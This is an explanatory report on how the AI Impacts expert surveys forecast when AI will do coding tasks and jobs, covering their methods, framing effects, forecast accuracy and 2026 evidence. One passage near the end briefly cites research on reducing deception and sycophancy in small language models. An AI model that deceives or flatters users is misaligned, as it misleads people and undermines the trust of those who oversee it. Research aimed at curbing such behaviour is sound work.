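# How machine-learning researchers, as surveyed, rank coding against other occupations

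## What the surveys asked and how the answers become dates

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of questionnaires that the research group AI Impacts sends to people who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues. In much of it, respondents forecast when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, when it could take over particular jobs, and when it could do all human work. AI Impacts has kept the questions almost unchanged since 2016, so one can compare the dates a single professional community gives for coding with those it gives for other work.

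The published surveys name only four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. None asked about programmers or software engineers. Respondents could bring up such a job only by writing it in as a candidate for the last occupation that machines will take over. The surveys did ask about a few separate coding tasks, most of which the 2023 respondents expected AI to manage within ten years. Any ranking of the programmer's job against other occupations therefore has to be inferred from answers to other questions.

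### The four surveys and their samples

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led every edition. The first, in May and June 2016, surveyed authors from the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the field's main conferences (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The second, in 2022, drew on the same two conferences. The team randomly divided the 2021 authors with another group running its own survey and wrote to its share (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In October 2023, the team widened the pool to six venues and offered every participant $50, after a pilot in which paid invitations did much better than unpaid ones (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

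| Survey | Authors contacted | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 (two conferences) | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | about 4,271 (two conferences) | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 18,459 working addresses (six venues) | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | unpublished | unpublished | unpublished |

Adding four venues to the original two could have made the results harder to compare with earlier years if researchers at the new venues gave different forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the full account of the 2022 and 2023 surveys, compared respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had not. The two groups' dates differed by less than a year for all but three of the milestones compared. The widest gap, about six years, was for the automation of every occupation, which both groups placed around a century away.

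A fourth survey went out in 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, dated 31 October 2025, Grace described its results as "coming soon", but none had appeared by early December 2026. The newest public answers therefore date from October 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still cites the 2023 survey's date for human-level AI.

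### What respondents were dating

The questions come in three kinds, each with its own test. The survey defines a task as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced labs could, in under a year, build a system that does it. Respondents are to ignore whether any lab would want to.

An occupation is "fully automatable" once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Here too the instructions tell respondents to ignore adoption ("Think feasibility, not adoption"), along with any part of a job in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Respondents should therefore leave out licensing rules, customers' tastes and the cost of replacing a fleet of trucks. Someone who dates the automation of truck driving to 2030 is not predicting how many truck drivers will have work in 2031.

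The questions about all human work come in two versions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which every occupation has become fully automatable. Respondents in 2023 put the two about 70 years apart, although they sound like nearly the same event. Respondents who got the FAOL question had first dated the automation of the four named occupations, and then of one they chose as likely to be among the last automated. Those who got the HLMI question did not date individual occupations first, but they were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

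For ranking coding, the important difference is between the task test and the occupation test. The task test has no cost clause, so if a lab could build a system that makes a secure payment website at ten times a contractor's fee, the task would count as feasible, but the system would not make web developers "fully automatable". The task test also allows a lab most of a year to build something that does not exist yet. One would therefore expect the task date to come before the occupation date, even for identical work. Grace and colleagues chart tasks, occupations and general milestones together, using different symbols for each, and warn that the different question formats may influence the answers.

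### From three numbers to a date

Each respondent sees only part of the questionnaire. In 2023 the survey software randomly assigned each person four of the 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 answers. The HLMI question received 1,714 usable answers and the FAOL question 774. The 2016 task dates are based on much less data, with as few as 24 respondents for some tasks.

The software also assigned each person at random to one of two framings, and kept to it throughout:

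- In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents give the number of years until they see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of the milestone.
- In the fixed-years framing, they give the chance of the milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last figure is 40, a slip in an early edition that the team has kept for consistency.

Both framings produce three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts then discard answers that make no sense, mainly those in which the probability that a milestone has been reached falls over time. In 2023, discarding these and incomplete answers removed under 8% of the total. The analysts keep answers of "never" and enter them as 100 million years.

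Next comes a curve for each person. Three points leave most years blank, so the analysts fit a gamma distribution, a standard description of how long one waits for something to happen. Its cumulative curve starts at zero today, can only rise, and approaches 100% with a long tail for late arrivals. Two numbers fix it. The shape, $k$, governs how long the curve stays near the floor before it climbs, and the scale, $\theta$, stretches the whole thing along the time axis. The chance that the milestone has arrived within $t$ years is

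$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta}x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx,$$

where $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total come to 100%. The computer looks for the $k$ and $\theta$ that make the squared gaps between the curve and the respondent's three probabilities as small as possible.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points exactly, but it fits a third only if that point lies on the same curve. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 20. Only one gamma curve fits both answers (shape about 4.5, scale about 4.8 years), and it reaches 90% at roughly 35 years. If the respondent instead puts 90% at 100 years, no gamma curve fits all three answers, so the fitted curve can only approximate them.

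Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the 2023 fits and found that in the worst cases the curve runs through two of the points and misses the third. One respondent put the chance of a milestone at 90% within 150 years; the fitted curve has it at 99.98%. But in the poor fits he examined, the missed point was always the 10% or the 90% answer, never the 50% one. When he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the aggregate barely moved, so the gamma curves distort some individual views but have little effect on the published dates.

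Finally, for each future year, the analysts take the simple mean of all respondents' probabilities from the fitted curves. These means form the aggregate forecast, and the date reported in headlines is the year in which it reaches 50%.

Suppose three respondents' curves give probabilities of 90%, 57% and 3% that a milestone will have happened by a particular year. The mean is (90 + 57 + 3) / 3 = 50%, so this is the 50% year, although nobody gave 50%. Two of the three think the milestone will more likely than not have happened by then, and the third thinks it almost certainly will not have. A 50% year is therefore not necessarily the date by which half of researchers expect the milestone, or the typical researcher's own even-odds date. The median of the three curves is 57% in that year, so using the median would have given an earlier date.

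The analysts average probabilities rather than the years people give because some respondents write "never". In the 2023 data that Adamczewski tabulates, the median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years. Fewer than one respondent in 200 entering "never" is enough to produce a mean that large. When the analysts average probabilities, a "never" counts as zero in every year, which lowers the aggregate only a little. The drawback is that the mean barely changes whether a sceptic gives a probability of 3% or 0.01%.

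### How much the framing matters

Respondents give points on the same curve under both framings, so a perfectly consistent forecaster would give matching answers to both, but real respondents don't. In 2023, the aggregate forecast from the fixed-probabilities half reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years, while the aggregate from the fixed-years half reached it in 34. Pooling the two gives the published date, 24 years out.

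The two framings produce different answers even before any curve-fitting. Adamczewski's tables of raw answers show that people asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years. People asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median answer reached 50% only at the 40-year mark. The fixed-years framing has given later dates in all three published surveys. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which framing is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

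A change of wording can move a date by 17 years, more than the 13 years the HLMI forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which is a good reason to distrust any single date. Rankings should be less affected, because every milestone gets a mix of both framings and the fixed-years framing tends to give later dates for all of them. Two milestones a year or two apart could still swap places.

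### Who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers contacted in 2023 did not reply. In the FAQ, Grace says this is ordinary for this kind of survey. An analysis of 199 online surveys found a median response rate of 26%, with about 10% expected for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people. Even with a normal response rate, the people who reply could still differ considerably from those who don't, and whether they do matters more than whether the rate is normal.

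People with strong views on AI timelines may have been more likely to take part. But the invitation said only that the survey concerned "the future of AI progress", and the payment gave researchers with little interest in the topic a reason to respond. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive, so enthusiasts for the topic cannot have been most of the sample.

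Another objection is that respondents skipped questions they found silly or too hard. Grace replies that on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and that the counts for individual questions are small because questions were randomly assigned. She adds that 95% of the 2023 respondents finished the survey. In 2022, 73% did. The most-skipped question was the fixed-probabilities version of the one about the occupation of AI researcher, which about 90% still answered.

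The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers with Asian undergraduate degrees replied at 84% of the average rate, and those who replied expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Grace concludes that an unbiased survey would have produced somewhat earlier dates. They should be less than a year earlier, because this group's share of the HLMI respondents whose region is known would have risen only from about 39% to about 46% if it had replied at the average rate.

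Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Grace and colleagues found that most such traits had no significant link to HLMI forecasts, but they report no such check for the coding tasks. The shortage is harder to dismiss for those tasks, because day-to-day work at a company might well change a researcher's view of them.

All these comparisons are between respondents and other people on the same mailing list, so they cannot show whether the list itself is skewed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* repeats the complaint that surveys of this kind may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Someone who doubts that machine learning will get far is less likely to publish at NeurIPS.

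The first weakness Grace lists in the survey is that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable". The predictions change with the framing of the question, and AI researchers differ so widely from one another that most of them must be far wrong. She advises readers to treat the dates as rough estimates, and defends collecting them because AI policy already depends on somebody's guess about the future, usually an unstated one.

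## When researchers expected AI to do particular coding tasks

Six of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey involve writing software or running machine-learning experiments. Respondents in 2016 and 2022 had also estimated a date for one of them, writing short Python programs, but the other five were new. The expected dates range from about two to nineteen years after the survey, depending on the task.

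| Task | What the system gets | What it must produce | Place among the 39 tasks | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | A specification and some examples | Concise, readable code for an algorithm such as quicksort | 1st | about 2025 |
| Payment website | A set of specifications | A site built from scratch, including secure payment | 14th | by 2028 |
| Fine-tune an open language model | One sentence | A better score on a chosen benchmark | 18th | by 2028 |
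| Find and patch a security flaw | One sentence | A fix in an open-source project with over 100,000 users | 33rd | about 2030 to 2033 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | A published study | A replication that meets the field's reproducibility standards | 35th | 2035 |
| Run a study and write the paper | A one-sentence research question | A paper good enough for a leading conference | 37th | 2042 |

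The places follow the order in which Grace and colleagues chart the milestones, leaving out the occupations and the two questions about all human work. Adjacent milestones may be only months apart. The years for the two research tasks come from the January 2024 preprint, which puts them 12 and 19 years ahead. The range for the security task is an inference, based on its place after writing a bestselling novel, which AI Impacts puts at about 2030, and its absence from the six tasks that respondents dated more than ten years ahead.

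The Python task is far smaller than the others. Quicksort is a standard method of putting a list in order, and a competent programmer can write it in a few lines. The system has to write the program, and sorting the list itself does not count. A separate milestone covers a system that itself learns to sort lists much longer than any in its training data. Respondents ranked that milestone 23rd and expected AI to write a sorting program well before reaching it.

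Coding tasks are spread widely across this ranking. The Python task and the conference paper are separated by 35 of the 39 tasks, including most of the games, all the translation tasks and laundry folding by a robot.

### What goes with a later date

Unlike the Python task, all five new tasks include some version of the phrase "without more input from humans". The other two tasks the team added in 2023, house wiring and long-unsolved mathematics, include it too, and the seven rank anywhere from 14th to last. Respondents may well have added a few years for autonomy, but that cannot explain why they put the payment website at 2028 and the conference paper at 2042.

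The size of a task doesn't explain much about the forecasts either. A payment site needs pages for the customer, a server behind them and a secure connection to a payment provider. That is a lot more to build than a fine-tuning run (training an existing model a little further on new data), yet respondents expected AI to manage the website slightly earlier. The website task includes specifications, while the fine-tuning task has one sentence of instructions and a target that a computer can check. Any improvement on the benchmark is enough to meet that target.

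For the security task, the system has to find the problem before it can fix it. The research tasks also require work that other researchers would judge good enough, and respondents expected AI to do them later still.

The most useful comparison is between replicating a machine-learning paper and writing one. Both require running experiments without human help and meeting the field's standards, but respondents expected AI to be able to write a paper seven years later than it could replicate one. To replicate a paper, the AI starts from a finished study and has a rough idea of what result to expect. To write one, it has to start from a single sentence, work out which experiment would answer the question, and write it up convincingly. Respondents seem to have thought this extra work accounted for the gap, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the survey never changed one feature of a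 task while keeping the others fixed, and mostly different people dated the two tasks.

### Python was not always first

In 2016, researchers' median estimate gave AI a 50% chance of writing simple Python code within ten years. Of the 32 tasks in the survey, 13 had earlier medians, including folding laundry at 5.5 years and phone banking at six. These medians come from *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), a blog post from the research group Rethink Priorities. By 2022, the median date for Python was 2025, and only beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds had an earlier one, according to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. In 2023, Python had the earliest median of all the tasks.

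Robots that fold laundry stayed roughly the same number of years away in each survey. The 2016 respondents expected a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as a typical shop employee in 5.5 years, and the 2022 respondents expected it in five. In 2023 the task ranked 24th, which puts it between 2028 and 2030, or five to seven years away.

Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a reasonable-sounding number of years from the present, whatever the year. If they did only that, every forecast date would have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The median shift was three years. The laundry date moved 5.5 years later, close to what habit alone would produce, but the Python date moved a year earlier. Respondents seem to have revised at least the coding forecast because of something they had seen.

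The expected date moved earlier again in 2023, by about 2.5 years among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years. Grace and colleagues report a confidence interval from 0.7 years later to 5.7 years earlier, so the change is uncertain.

AI could already do this task when respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave future dates for it. Alexander dates the achievement to 2021, which makes the 2016 median five years too late. The survey team knowingly keeps achieved tasks on the list so that the editions stay comparable. Perhaps some respondents assumed that a question about the future could not be about something already done, and concluded that they had misunderstood the question.

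Alexander also looked at five other milestones, which nobody had achieved when respondents answered the 2022 survey. His judges thought ChatGPT met all five when it came out about three months after the survey closed. The respondents' median forecasts for the five ranged from four to ten years. They were underestimating how far the technology had come, so confusion about milestones that had already been met can explain only part of their error.

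The published aggregates are also less suited to tasks AI had already achieved, because both the fitted curves and the fixed-years framing leave little room for the answer "already". Alexander's figures are plain medians, though, so the curves cannot explain the errors he found. Python's first place in 2023 is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than it seems.

### How good the task forecasts have been

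Two people have graded the older forecasts, with rather different conclusions. *Scoring forecasts* judged that AI had publicly met ten of the 32 tasks by February 2023, when the 2016 medians implied about nine. The post also gives a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and what happened:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given to task $i$ and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if not. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25. The 2016 respondents scored 0.21. Had they expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.26, and with dates closer by the same factor, 0.29.

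The forecast for the coding task scored badly under this method. Respondents gave AI a 10% chance of achieving the task within three years and a 50% chance within ten. The post rounds down to the nearest stated probability, so the forecast counts as 10% at 5.5 years. AI had achieved the task by then, which gives an error of $(0.1-1)^2=0.81$. For laundry, the probability was 50% and AI had not achieved the task, so the error was only 0.25.

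For a ranking, the order matters more than the average date. In the post, randomly shuffling the forecasts among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31, which suggests that the 2016 respondents knew something about which tasks would come sooner, though a single shuffle is thin evidence. Alexander found almost no such knowledge in the 2022 answers, where the correlation between the tasks respondents expected soonest and those AI achieved was between 0.1 and 0.2. His test is also limited, because it covers less than a year and a single product accounts for five of the nine achieved tasks. Still, the low correlation is a reason to doubt that the forecasts put the 39 tasks in a reliable order.

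The grading involves judgment. Alexander counts the high-school history essay as achieved in 2023, but *Scoring forecasts* does not. Both also rely only on what developers have made public, so they are somewhat conservative about what was feasible.

The 2016 medians in the post come only from the fixed-probabilities framing, which tends to give earlier dates than the fixed-years framing. The effect is less consistent for individual tasks. Of ten tasks that *Scoring forecasts* checked, five had later dates under the fixed-years framing, three had the same dates and two had earlier ones.

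### The five newer coding tasks

Respondents expected AI to do these tasks around 2028 or later. Several of these forecasts have already proved too late, because AI did the tasks sooner. The forecasts could hardly have proved too early by the end of 2026, since the predicted dates had not arrived.

The security task is the clearest case of AI doing a task earlier than researchers expected. In August 2025, at the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, autonomous systems found and patched flaws in widely used open-source software, including some previously unknown ones. That was at least about five years before the 50% date.

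AI agents have also fine-tuned models. In PostTrainBench, a public test, an agent gets a small open model, a benchmark and ten hours on one graphics processor. By early 2026, agents were raising the models' scores well above the starting point. They did much worse than the companies that had made the models, but the survey's task requires only an improvement.

Commercial coding agents have been building complete web applications, including checkout, since about 2025. Whether they can build a secure payment website is somewhat debatable, since a demonstration doesn't establish that a site is secure. But the task counts as feasible if a leading lab could build a system that does it, and it would be hard to argue that none could.

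Replication is harder to judge. OpenAI's PaperBench test, from April 2025, had agents reproduce the results of 20 papers from ICML 2024, and the best agent earned 21% of the available marks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the score is weak evidence of what they can do in late 2026. PaperBench also bars agents from using the papers' original code, a restriction not in the survey question.

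Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to write a paper without further human input by 2042. The Tokyo company Sakana AI sent three papers generated by its system The AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference, with the organisers' agreement. One scored well enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned. A workshop is easier to get into than the main conference, and people had chosen which three papers to send. Later that year, a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, got into the main proceedings of ACL, the leading conference on language processing, although people still helped to prepare the manuscript. Neither case strictly meets the survey's condition, but both came about 17 years before the forecast date, and AI seems unlikely to need people to choose submissions and tidy manuscripts until 2042.

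### Mathematics, laundry and wiring

The last of the 39 tasks was to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, chosen from a list, with no further human input. Grace and colleagues report a forecast of a 50% chance that AI could do this by 2050, 27 years ahead. The question's examples are the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of that hypothesis, produced with AI, appeared in November 2026. Whether this meets the wording depends on how much the people involved contributed after setting the problem. Even if they contributed a lot, the forecast looks badly wrong, since its 50% date was still 24 years away.

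House wiring came 36th, with a 50% date of 2040. The system would have to physically install the wiring, given one sentence of instructions and the information about the house that a human would get. In 2023, researchers expected AI to wire a house two years before it could write a conference paper and ten years before it could solve a famous mathematics problem. The mathematical proof has now come, 14 years before the 2040 date for wiring.

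The 2016 respondents expected AI to fold laundry in about 2021 or 2022, some four years before they expected it to write simple Python code. AI reached the Python milestone in 2021, while Alexander still listed laundry as unachieved in 2023. The robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot emptying a dryer and folding the clothes in October 2024, but the milestone also requires the robot to fold as fast as a shop employee.

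These cases suggest that researchers underestimated progress on work with symbols relative to work with physical objects. *Scoring forecasts* similarly concluded that text and coding had moved faster than respondents expected in 2016, and robotics and game playing more slowly. Across all kinds of task, the 2016 forecasts were not consistently too early or too late. Alexander counted six milestones that came sooner than forecast and six that came later or had not happened.

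His count for 2022 is far more lopsided, with nine early and none late, but none could have been late yet because the earliest median date in that survey was 2024 and he was writing in 2023. A better sign of error is that eight of the nine came before the date to which respondents had given a 10% chance. With 32 well-calibrated forecasts, about three would be expected to come that early.

A simple split between symbolic and physical tasks doesn't explain the slow progress on games. Angry Birds and Starcraft need no robot, yet both missed the dates researchers predicted in 2016, possibly because labs lost interest in them. A lab might have been able to beat the best Angry Birds players in 2020 if it had spent a year trying, in which case the task was feasible but the graders couldn't have known. That explanation is less convincing for laundry, because robotics companies have worked on it for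 years and have a strong commercial reason to succeed.

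## How AI research ranks against truck driving, sales and surgery

All three published surveys asked when machines could take over four named occupations, and respondents gave AI researcher the latest date each time. In the 2023 survey, they expected retail sales and truck driving to become fully automatable by about 2035, surgery after 2053, and AI research later still.

| Occupation | 50% year in the 2016 survey | 50% year in the 2023 survey | Change from 2022 to 2023 |
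|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | about 2035 | almost none |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | between 2031 and 2035 | 3.5 years earlier |
| Surgeon | 2053 | after 2053 | 6 years earlier |
| AI researcher | roughly 2096 to 2140, depending on region | after surgeon, before 2116 | 22 years earlier |

Grace and colleagues plot the occupation dates from 2022 and 2023 but don't print the years. The 2023 ranges come from the dated milestones on either side of each job in their chart, and from their remark that truck driver, salesperson and surgeon all had later dates than in 2016. All four jobs had later dates in 2022 than in 2023. The last column covers only respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities.

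For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues report dates for the automation of AI research only by the region where respondents took their first degree. Europeans expected it in 80 years, Asians in 109 and North Americans in about 124. Every region put it later than truck driving, sales and surgery. These regional figures are based on few people, since only 97 respondents in all answered the question about automating every occupation. The Asian group's answers are also contradictory, because they put the automation of every occupation 104 years away, about five years before that of AI research.

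The order is also the same whether respondents gave years or probabilities. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, those who gave years had median estimates of 10 years until a 50% chance of automation for truck drivers, 13.5 for salespeople, 30 for surgeons and 50 for AI researchers. Those who gave probabilities had median estimates of a 50% chance of automation within 50 years for surgeons and 10% for AI researchers.

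The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire lists the four jobs in a single grid, so each respondent estimated automation dates for all four side by side. This ranking therefore reflects comparisons that individual people made, whereas the dates for any two of the 39 tasks came mostly from different people. Seeing their own job next to truck driving may have led some respondents to exaggerate the difference.

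The one in ten people who skipped the AI-researcher item probably would not have changed its place by answering. Even if all of them had been certain that AI research would come before surgery, the average for everyone else would have had to be about 45% for AI research in the year when surgery reached 50%. In 2016 the two jobs were much further apart than that.

The order of truck driver and salesperson is less certain. Respondents expected machines to be able to do the truck driver's job four years before the salesperson's in the 2016 survey, but slightly after it in the 2023 survey. They also disagreed widely about sales. In the raw 2023 answers that Adamczewski examined, the middle half of those asked about 2043 gave between a 30% and a 90% chance that machines could do the job by then. With that much disagreement, a difference of a year or two between jobs means little.

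### What changed between 2022 and 2023

Grace and colleagues compared the two surveys using trimmed means, averages that leave out the highest and lowest answers. The date for AI researcher moved about 22 years earlier, with a confidence interval of 9 to 35 years. The date for surgeon moved by six years, with an interval from almost zero to nearly 12. The estimated change for truck driver was close to zero, with an interval extending about two and a half years in each direction.

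The wider pool of venues in 2023 does not explain this, because researchers from the old and new venues gave dates within half a year of each other for all four jobs.

Forecasts of distant dates can shift by more years than forecasts of near ones, so the 22-year shift does not prove that respondents changed their minds more about research than about sales. Sales and truck driving make a fairer comparison because respondents gave them similar dates, and only the sales forecast clearly changed. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and a system that could hold a conversation was more obviously relevant to selling than to driving.

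Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, respondents moved their predicted automation date earlier for AI researchers and later for the other three occupations. AI researchers still had the latest date of the four.

### Which job would be last of all

For the write-in question about which occupation would be among the last automated, Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers using the job families in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The five most popular were:

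| Job family | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

The job family in the first row includes software and web developers, but also mathematicians, statisticians and computer research scientists, the closest match to an AI researcher. The published results don't divide the 91 answers by job title, so programmers could account for most of them or hardly any.

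This was not a majority view either, as the 91 answers equal about 12% of the 774 people who went on to give a usable date for every occupation. Scientific jobs were a close second. If many of the 91 were researchers or mathematicians, the two largest groups would mostly reflect the same opinion, that research will take longest to automate.

Respondents also estimated when the job they had named could be automated. AI Impacts reports that in 2016 the median was 100 years for an even chance of automation, twice the median for AI researcher. The typical respondent thought some other job would take decades longer to automate than AI research. AI research comes last in the grid partly because the grid covers only four jobs.

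### Tasks and jobs in one order

Part of the combined order that Grace and colleagues chart for 2023 looks like this:

| Milestone | Type | 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code | Task | about 2025 |
| Build a payment website | Task | by 2028 |
| Find and patch a security flaw | Task | about 2030 to 2033 |
| Retail salesperson | Job | between 2031 and 2035 |
| Truck driver | Job | about 2035 |
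| Replicate a machine-learning paper | Task | 2035 |
| Run a study and write the paper | Task | 2042 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | Task | 2045 |
| Every task (HLMI) | All work | 2047 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem | Task | 2050 |
| Surgeon | Job | after 2053 |
| AI researcher | Job | after surgeon, before 2116 |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | All work | 2116 |

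In the chart, patching a security flaw in widely used software comes directly before retail salesperson, and replicating a paper comes directly after truck driver. This order doesn't show that respondents found the patch about as hard to automate as shop work, because the patch only has to be feasible for a leading lab, while a machine salesperson has to beat a person on both quality and cost. Grace and colleagues warn about this mix of question formats, which also puts surgeon and AI researcher after "every task", although both jobs consist of tasks.

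AI Impacts gave an example of the problem when discussing the 2016 results. That year's chart showed a later date for AI researcher than for "math research", but this doesn't show that AI research is harder, because "math research" was a task, proving publishable theorems. A question about the occupation of mathematics researcher should have produced a later date than the task did.

One task in the 2023 survey closely resembles part of a listed job. Respondents expected AI to be able to run a study and write a conference paper by 2042, at least 11 years before they expected it to replace AI researchers. Some of that gap must reflect the rest of the job, such as choosing the research question, which is given in one sentence in the task description. Some of it probably comes from asking about a job rather than a task. There is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from this difference in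 wording, because the other three occupations have no similar task for comparison.

### Why respondents might put AI research last

One possible reason AI research ranks near the end is that once it was automated, every remaining job would soon be automated too. Machines that could do the research could also work on the software and robots those jobs require. AI research would then be among the last jobs to be automated even if it were not especially hard.

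If respondents reasoned this way, they should have expected all occupations to be automated soon after AI research. In 2016 their median forecasts were 50 years for AI research and 90 years for all occupations. Building robots takes time, but it is hard to see why it would take 40 years with automated researchers working on it.

Respondents were also unsure about the feedback loop itself. They rated the argument that AI doing nearly all research and development would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, half thought the argument was unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct, and in 2023 the median answer was "even chance". Belief at that level could have influenced some respondents' dates, but it is too weak to explain why the group as a whole put AI research last.

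The changes in forecasts between 2022 and 2023 slightly support this explanation. The forecast date for automating AI researchers moved 22 years earlier, while the date for the write-in job moved about 32 years earlier and the date for automating all occupations moved about 38. This pattern would be expected if respondents thought automated research would speed up the automation of other jobs. But distant dates tend to move further anyway, so the pattern would probably look similar without that belief.

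Another possibility is that people overrate the difficulty of their own work. Researchers know about the failed experiments and judgment calls in AI research, but may picture a salesperson as someone who answers questions and takes payment. The popularity of computing and mathematical jobs in the write-in answers fits this explanation. If this were the full explanation, respondents should also have put their own field's tasks last, but they expected AI to write a machine-learning paper three years before it could routinely prove publishable theorems, and most of them are not mathematicians. A proper test would be to have surgeons and salespeople fill in the same grid and see whether each profession puts itself last.

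A job counts as "fully automatable" only when machines can do all of it better and more cheaply than people. This demanding definition helps explain why full automation of the AI researcher's job comes so long after the paper-writing task. It explains much less about the order of the four jobs, because it applies to all of them. The cost condition should even make AI research automatable sooner than sales, since a machine would have to undercut some of the highest salaries in technology rather than a shop assistant's wage.

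The simplest explanation is that respondents thought original research in any field was very hard for machines. Of the 39 tasks, the three they expected machines to manage last were writing a machine-learning paper, proving publishable theorems and solving a famous open problem. All three are original research, and only the first is in machine learning. The write-in answers for scientific jobs also support this explanation. Respondents may have put the date for AI researcher some years later because they overrated their own work, but they gave late dates for research in general.

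### Evidence from AI research in 2026

The question concerns "present-day" occupations, so the 2023 respondents were estimating when AI research as it existed in 2023 could be automated. Much of that job was writing code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so it has taken over a large part of the work respondents had in mind, but not all of it.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company had also seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The survey's definition requires "unaided" machines, and by this measure AI worked unaided on about one code change in eight. Code changes are only one product of a researcher's work, and the figure comes from a single company,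 so it doesn't show how much of the job AI has taken over. The company's account has since shifted. In November senior executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents research ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Someone had already defined each problem and how to measure success, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again.

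AI does worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

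These results fit the respondents' view of which research tasks are hard for AI. They expected AI to be able to fine-tune a model against a benchmark 14 years before it could turn a one-sentence question into a finished paper, and by 2026 agents were much stronger on tasks where a score could guide them. Their estimate of how long the rest of the job would take looks far less convincing. They expected that automating the job would take at least 30 years, but within three years of the survey, AI agents were outperforming experienced researchers on some well-defined research problems.

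Surgery gives more reason to doubt the order. In 2025 a robot developed at Johns Hopkins University carried out the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal on eight pig organs without human help. The organs were outside the body, so the test fell far short of operating on a living patient, and further short of doing a surgeon's whole job. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading labs, so it is hard to argue from the progress so far that machines will replace surgeons before AI researchers.

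Newer expert forecasts do not necessarily help with the ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP, a panel that regularly surveys experts about AI, describes a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Because panellists give one probability for the whole scenario, their answers cannot show whether they expect AI to take over software engineering before research.

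## Why "every occupation" is dated some 70 years after "every task"

In all three published surveys, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task many decades before they could do every occupation.

| Survey | 10% year, every task (HLMI) | 10% year, every occupation (FAOL) | 50% year, every task (HLMI) | 50% year, every occupation (FAOL) | Gap between the 50% years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
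| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The dates come from a table in the 2025 article by Grace and colleagues. The article's text gives the 2016 FAOL date as 2136, but 2138 matches the original results, which put FAOL 122 years away.

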